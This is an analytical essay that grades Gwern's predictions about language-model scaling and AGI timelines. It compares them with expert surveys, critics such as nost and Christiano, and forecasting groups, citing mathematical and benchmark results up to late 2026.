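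Alexander suspects that the 2016 success was partly luck. Respondents may choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a task of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2138.

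Both surveys look less accurate after the mathematical results of October 2026. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). That month's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The two groups' forecasts were too late by about 40 and 11 years.

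Professional forecasters also underestimated language models. In a mid-2021 contest that Planned Obsolescence describes, they predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57% in June 2022, but it was 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they predicted 13% and the result was 50%. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which scores 60% on MMLU, before the contest began, so an existing model could already beat their forecast for the following year. The AI researcher who ran the contest had expected even slower progress on MATH. His forecasts for 2023 were much better, which counts against Gwern's claim that experts don't learn from their failures.

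The evidence supports Gwern's view that most experts were too slow to see what language models would do. It doesn't show that he would have scored better on the same questions, because he gave no dates for them. He also admitted in the essay that he did not know what abilities the next large model would have.

### Two objections from 2021

nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted much of Gwern's argument. The author, a blogger who had read tens of thousands of samples from language models, agreed that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement was about speed. If the important abilities lie in the last tiny fraction of the loss, a model might need far more compute than anyone could buy before it became noticeably smarter.

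Gwern cited the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence that this was already happening. He had measured it partly by how many poems he had to read to find a good one: a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and as few as three to five with GPT-3. nost replied that this measures how often a model fails, but not what kind of mistakes it makes. GPT-3 could keep a summary of a Harry Potter film plausible for longer than GPT-2 could, but then it killed the headmaster Dumbledore and had him reappear alive in the hospital. In nost's view, larger models mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

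nost also distrusted OpenAI's tests. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The examples might also help a large model guess what the tester wants, without teaching it anything. In one experiment on French translation, another researcher found that many of GPT-3's failures without examples came from not attempting a translation at all, and that a clearer instruction could do the same job as the examples.

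nost's forecast was that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine writing but stay weak at abstract reasoning, and GPT-4 would still bring Dumbledore back to life, only less often. The prediction about GPT-4 was broadly right, since it continued to contradict itself and invent facts. The prediction about reasoning was wrong by 2026, as the mathematics shows. However, nost was writing about models that learn by predicting text, and later models also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the results don't cleanly settle the original dispute over scale alone.

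In November 2021, nost published the draft with a note acknowledging that early results from a large set of tests included some sudden jumps, at around 100 billion parameters. Gwern considered such jumps very important. He argued that although loss falls smoothly, nobody could say how low it had to fall before a model could hack computers, so a smooth curve offers little warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be gradual, replied that the jumps were basically measurement artifacts.

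For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its score on the test rises from 0.1% to 11% and then 60%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill grew steadily. But this only partly answers Gwern, because a program that hacks computers must also get every step right, and a forecaster who knows only the loss still can't tell when it will do so. Christiano offered to predict revenue or any benchmark his opponents named, and complained that their questions were too vague to bet on.

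### The two-year forecast of May 2022

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern looked back at the two years since GPT-3 and forecast the next two. He later added bracketed notes, some dated 2025. The table lists eight of the clearest predictions. The verdicts in its last two columns are separate from Gwern's own.

| Prediction | Gwern's later note | By mid-2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
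| Large companies will fear bad publicity too much to give the public direct access to their models | "The most important wrong prediction" | Wrong. Google, Microsoft and Meta all released chatbots | Wrong |
| Video generation will be the next to fall, though it may take a long time | None | Partly right. OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 but had not released it | Right. Several companies sell it |
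| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and record companies sued them | Right | Right |
| PaLM will be the peak for dense parameter counts | None | Right, as far as developers have published sizes | Unclear, because leading developers keep sizes secret |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples without special methods | "Not yet proven", and researchers abandoned the work | Not shown | Not shown |
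| Automated theorem proving may be near a sudden advance | None | Early signs. DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 | Right |
| China is probably overrated | None | Plausible | Doubtful, with Chinese models only months behind |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | None | Doubtful. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week | Wrong |

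By the original deadline, Gwern's forecast about music had clearly succeeded and his forecast about the release of chatbots had clearly failed. If the deadline is extended to 2026, his most impressive success is mathematics. He had pointed to models that could write code, reason in steps and draw on mathematical knowledge from text, and had suggested that progress would speed up after an expensive start. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). But Gwern introduced the idea with "Perhaps math?", so he deserves less credit than if he had forecast it confidently.

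Events up to 2026 count against Gwern's forecast on self-driving cars. He thought that cars could not run the largest models, safety would demand extreme reliability, and established companies were too cautious and too attached to their old systems. He suggested that a bold new company might succeed. Instead the leader is Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. It gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Gwern's worry about rare failures was still sound. California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

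The prediction about parameter counts applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. Gwern based it on Chinchilla, which had shown that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters each time, so it can have a much larger total without a matching increase in computation. Some later mixture-of-experts models passed a trillion parameters, but they don't count against the forecast.

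Gwern expected very large vision models to stop being vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a model to make mistakes. The question remains unanswered, which he attributes partly to a shift towards smaller models. He also expected DeepMind to build a successor to Gato, a single model that could play games, chat and control a robot arm. Google's rush to build Gemini ended that project, and he lists whether a larger Gato would have generalized better as "Unknown".

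In grading his forecast, Gwern treats ChatGPT as an excuse for one prediction and as confirmation of another. He predicted that large companies would keep their models private, and he says he doesn't feel bad about this because nobody could have foreseen how popular ChatGPT would become. But in the same forecast he wrote that at least one big surprise would probably happen, and in his note he names ChatGPT as that surprise. If he thought such a shock was likely, he should have been less sure that companies would stay cautious. He was right, however, that the striking applications would come from startups, since OpenAI was one.

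Few of the predictions came with probabilities, so Gwern's Brier score and calibration can't be calculated. Many also lack a clear test for success, and Gwern did most of the grading himself. For instance, he predicted that neural networks would replace older methods for analyzing tables of data. He later marked this "largely true" but noted that specialists in the older methods still deny it. A third party also evaluated the forecast in October 2024.

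## When Gwern expects AGI, and how the date has moved

Gwern's 2020 and 2022 forecasts gave no date for AGI, apart from the footnote calculation that produced 2027 and 2038. In August 2024, Patel asked him how his timeline had changed over 20 years. Gwern recalled that from about 2005 to 2010 he put AGI "somewhere well past like 2050", though close enough that he might live to see it. After AlexNet in 2012, his date came about two years closer every year. By 2024 he considered 2028 a "good personal planning starting point".

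He gave no probability for AGI by 2028 and did not define AGI. He may have thought AGI more likely than not by then, or only likely enough to plan for. The weaker claim could still be right if 2028 passed without AGI.

Working backwards from 2028 at two years a year gives the following path:

| Year of the estimate | AGI date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2052 | 40 |
| 2016 | 2044 | 28 |
| 2020 | 2036 | 16 |
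| 2024 | 2028 | 4 |

Each year that passes brings the date two years closer, so the wait shrinks by three years. Gwern himself gave only the last date in the table. The path doesn't quite fit his description, since 2052 is barely past 2050. If he expected AGI in 2060 when AlexNet appeared, the date must have moved closer by about 2.7 years a year. He was speaking from memory, and the real path was probably less smooth. He recalled thinking a few times that he had gone too far, for instance when reinforcement learning projects stalled after AlphaGo.

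The trend could not have lasted much longer. A four-year wait that shrinks by three years each year reaches zero in 16 months, which would have been around the end of 2025.

### Slow updating or surprising news?

A forecaster who knows that next year they will predict AGI two years sooner than they do today should change the date now. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40% and thinks next year's news is equally likely to be encouraging or disappointing. If encouraging news would raise the estimate to 60%, disappointing news must lower it to 20%, because the two have to average 40%. If disappointing news would leave it at 40%, today's estimate should already be 50%.

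Gwern's expected date for AGI moved steadily earlier for 12 years, although the passage of time alone should make it slightly later. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely at any point in the next 20 years expects it in 10 years on average. After a year without AGI, 19 years remain and the average wait is 9.5 years, so the expected date is half a year later.

That doesn't prove he made a mistake. Suppose that in 2012 he gave a 10% chance to Moravec's view that enough computing power would bring AGI fairly soon. If Moravec was right, Gwern's estimate would move mostly in one direction, towards 100%, even if he responded correctly to every piece of evidence. Something he had considered unlikely would just have turned out to be true.

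Still, slow updating probably explains part of the drift. By 2018 he had seen six years of revisions in the same direction and could have anticipated the next one. In the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, a conversation with the blogger Adam Mastroianni, he says the scaling idea had interested him since about 2011 but had not "snapped into place" until GPT-3. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), he asks Moravec "why were we all wrong?" and whether some key fact or experiment was missing.

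Legg's forecasts appear to have needed much less revision. Gwern remembers Legg's blog posts as predicting the first generalist system around 2019, the first roughly human-like agents with general abilities around 2025, and AGI by 2030. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and coding agents had become popular by early 2026, so the first two dates look good. But Gwern was recalling them in 2024, when he already knew about GPT-2, and "generalist system" is vague enough to fit several years. If his memory is right, his own forecast moved over more than a decade towards a date that Legg had already published.

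Moravec's date moved in the opposite direction. In 1988 he predicted human-level robots in 40 years, or about 2028. The interviewer in Robot Books.com's *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) pointed out that he still expected them in 40 years. His date had moved a year later every year, which is as predictable as a date that moves steadily earlier.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved it earlier, partly because of faster progress on long coding tasks, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it slightly earlier again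 in August 2026.

### Planning for 2028

Gwern's case for planning around 2028 is that he would lose little if AGI came later. He can describe a project clearly and leave the work to a future AI. If AGI takes longer, he can go back and do the project himself, and he wouldn't have finished many projects in three years anyway. He therefore tries to limit himself to work he enjoys (an AI "cannot eat ice cream for you", as he puts it), proposals that an AI could carry out later, and records of his preferences and judgments.

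The argument requires little confidence in the date. Suppose doing a project that AGI would soon have done wastes four months, while mistakenly putting one off loses the equivalent of one month. Waiting is then better if the chance of AGI arriving in time is above 20%, where the expected losses are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). So Gwern could sensibly plan around 2028 while believing that AGI would probably come later.

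This works well for essays and software, which are easy to postpone, but it is a poor guide to decisions that are hard to reverse. A student who abandons medical training because AI will soon replace doctors can't easily recover the lost years if it doesn't. The rule also needs a point at which to stop waiting, and Gwern didn't set one, so someone following it could wait forever. Someone who followed Moravec's dates from 1988 to 1998 would have waited ten years and still had 40 to go.

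His later experience gives the plan some support. He says a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 can turn a two-sentence idea about the science in the novel *Dune* into a decent essay. He also used AI models to draft his questions for Moravec at short notice, and lists two of the models as coauthors. In these cases he supplied the idea and a model did much of the work, before anyone had built an undisputed AGI.

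### What language models lacked in 2025

OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 Gwern argued that much of their value lay in producing training data. When o1 solves a problem after many false starts, OpenAI can remove them and train the next model on the clean solution. That model should then solve similar problems with less searching, and can attempt harder ones. DeepMind's Go programs had improved in much the same way. Gwern inferred that companies might keep their strongest models private and sell smaller ones trained on their output.

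He thought this might explain the sudden optimism of OpenAI's staff, who seemed to believe that one of the next models could automate AI research. After the comment drew strong reactions, he added that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He also allowed that the new training might give a single large boost before progress returned to normal.

Another commenter asked where the feedback would come from. A program can check a game result, some code or a formal proof, but not whether a summary of a book is good. An unreleased model produced OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026, which fits Gwern's expectation about private models. But those results leave the commenter's question open, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is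 checked in Lean* (November 2026).

In his 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern asks why language models had not produced a genuine breakthrough, even though tens of millions of people had used them seriously. He suggests two reasons. The first is that a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own work, and Gwern knows of nobody with comparable amnesia who has produced major new ideas. The second is that a model does nothing between requests, whereas people keep thinking in the background and sometimes come up with ideas unrelated to what they are doing.

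His proposed remedy is a "day-dreaming loop". A program picks two random items from a store of facts and asks a model to find a connection that isn't obvious. A second model rates the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go into the store, where the program can combine them with others. A store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs, almost all of them useless, so the search would take a lot of compute. Gwern's rough upper limit is 20 times the normal amount, although he also mentions roughly 100 times.

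The claim that models had made no breakthrough was out of date by 2026. Putera reports on the forum LessWrong that the mathematician Jared Lichtman described a solution by GPT-5.4 Pro as a proof from "The Book", Paul Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction.

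These results also weaken Gwern's suggestion that amnesia might be a sufficient explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model evidently didn't need months of accumulated experience with a problem to solve it. But people had chosen the problems. Gwern designed his loop to find connections that nobody would think to ask about, and solving known conjectures doesn't test that.

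In 2025 Gwern also linked models' fixed parameters to their difficulty with long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. People often do better as they go on, because they learn from failed attempts, and Gwern expected models that could learn during a task to show a similar pattern. However, even without such learning, cutting the error rate to 0.1% would give a model the same chance of completing 693 steps.

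The evaluation group METR measures how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. That figure rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Better training can evidently improve models a great deal. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, as Gwern does, that the lack of lasting memory is a major gap, but suggests that researchers may be close to filling it, in which case AGI could arrive sooner than expected.

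### Whether human taste goes last

Gwern expects companies to automate from the bottom up, because replacing junior staff is easier for everyone to accept than replacing executives. He also thinks AI will be too short-sighted to form original long-term strategies. A human chief executive with the taste of Steve Jobs would choose among proposals from a hierarchy of AI workers. Companies run this way should outcompete fully automated ones, whose decisions would be easy to justify but work out badly over time.

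One of his own poems is a small example of this division of labor. While writing it in 2025, he asked several models for ideas and got mostly failures. Then the Chinese model Kimi K2 produced a weak poem with a striking image of burning coal to power the chips that run an AI. Gwern recognized the image's potential and built a different poem around it. He has also said that the bottleneck in writing is increasingly having a good idea, though in this case the idea came from the model.

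Two results from late 2026 support different conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent to run them. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Its advantage came from deciding what to try and interpreting the results, which is close to what researchers mean by taste.

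In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to choose between proposals.

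The difference probably lies in how each test defines success. In *TasteVal*, experiments give a model feedback on its choices. A research report provides no such feedback, and its author must judge what readers need to know. Gwern's ice cream example concerns personal preference, which an AI can predict but not replace. His argument about companies also requires the chief executive to be better than AI at judging what will succeed. *TasteVal* suggests that people can lose that advantage where feedback is quick. Neither test covers strategies that take years to show results, where Gwern expects human judgment to last longest.

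### 2028 beside other forecasts

Gwern called 2028 "the Anthropic timeline", but in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" earlier, in late 2026 or early 2027. The company used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can work independently for weeks and can run as millions of copies.

In late 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a test for this forecast. Anthropic would clearly be wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, most remote scientific work within a company or most remote office jobs. Redwood estimated about a 6% chance that the forecast would come true by early 2027, partly because METR's trend pointed to tasks of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Progress has been faster than that, although METR's new tasks make the comparison inexact. In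 mathematics, AI has arguably reached Anthropic's standard. But according to Redwood, AI would have to automate research engineering almost completely by December 2026 to be on schedule for March 2027, and Epoch AI's results make that look unlikely.

Gwern does not seem to have published a new date. No title in *Blog Posts*, his index of short pieces up to September 2026, mentions one. In one of his questions for Moravec, he asks: if AI is behind Moravec's forecast of about 2040, what could language models lack that would take 14 more years to fix? This may suggest that Gwern finds 14 years implausibly long, but he wrote the questions with AI models, so the wording may not be his.

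Other forecasters now expect AGI sooner than Gwern does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the most optimistic of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

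*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that other people's views have changed in similar ways, though many remain skeptical. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had argued against Gwern's expectation of sudden jumps, predicts very rapid progress very soon and wants developers to pause. Much of this agreement comes from a single METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker if the true figure were near the bottom of that range.
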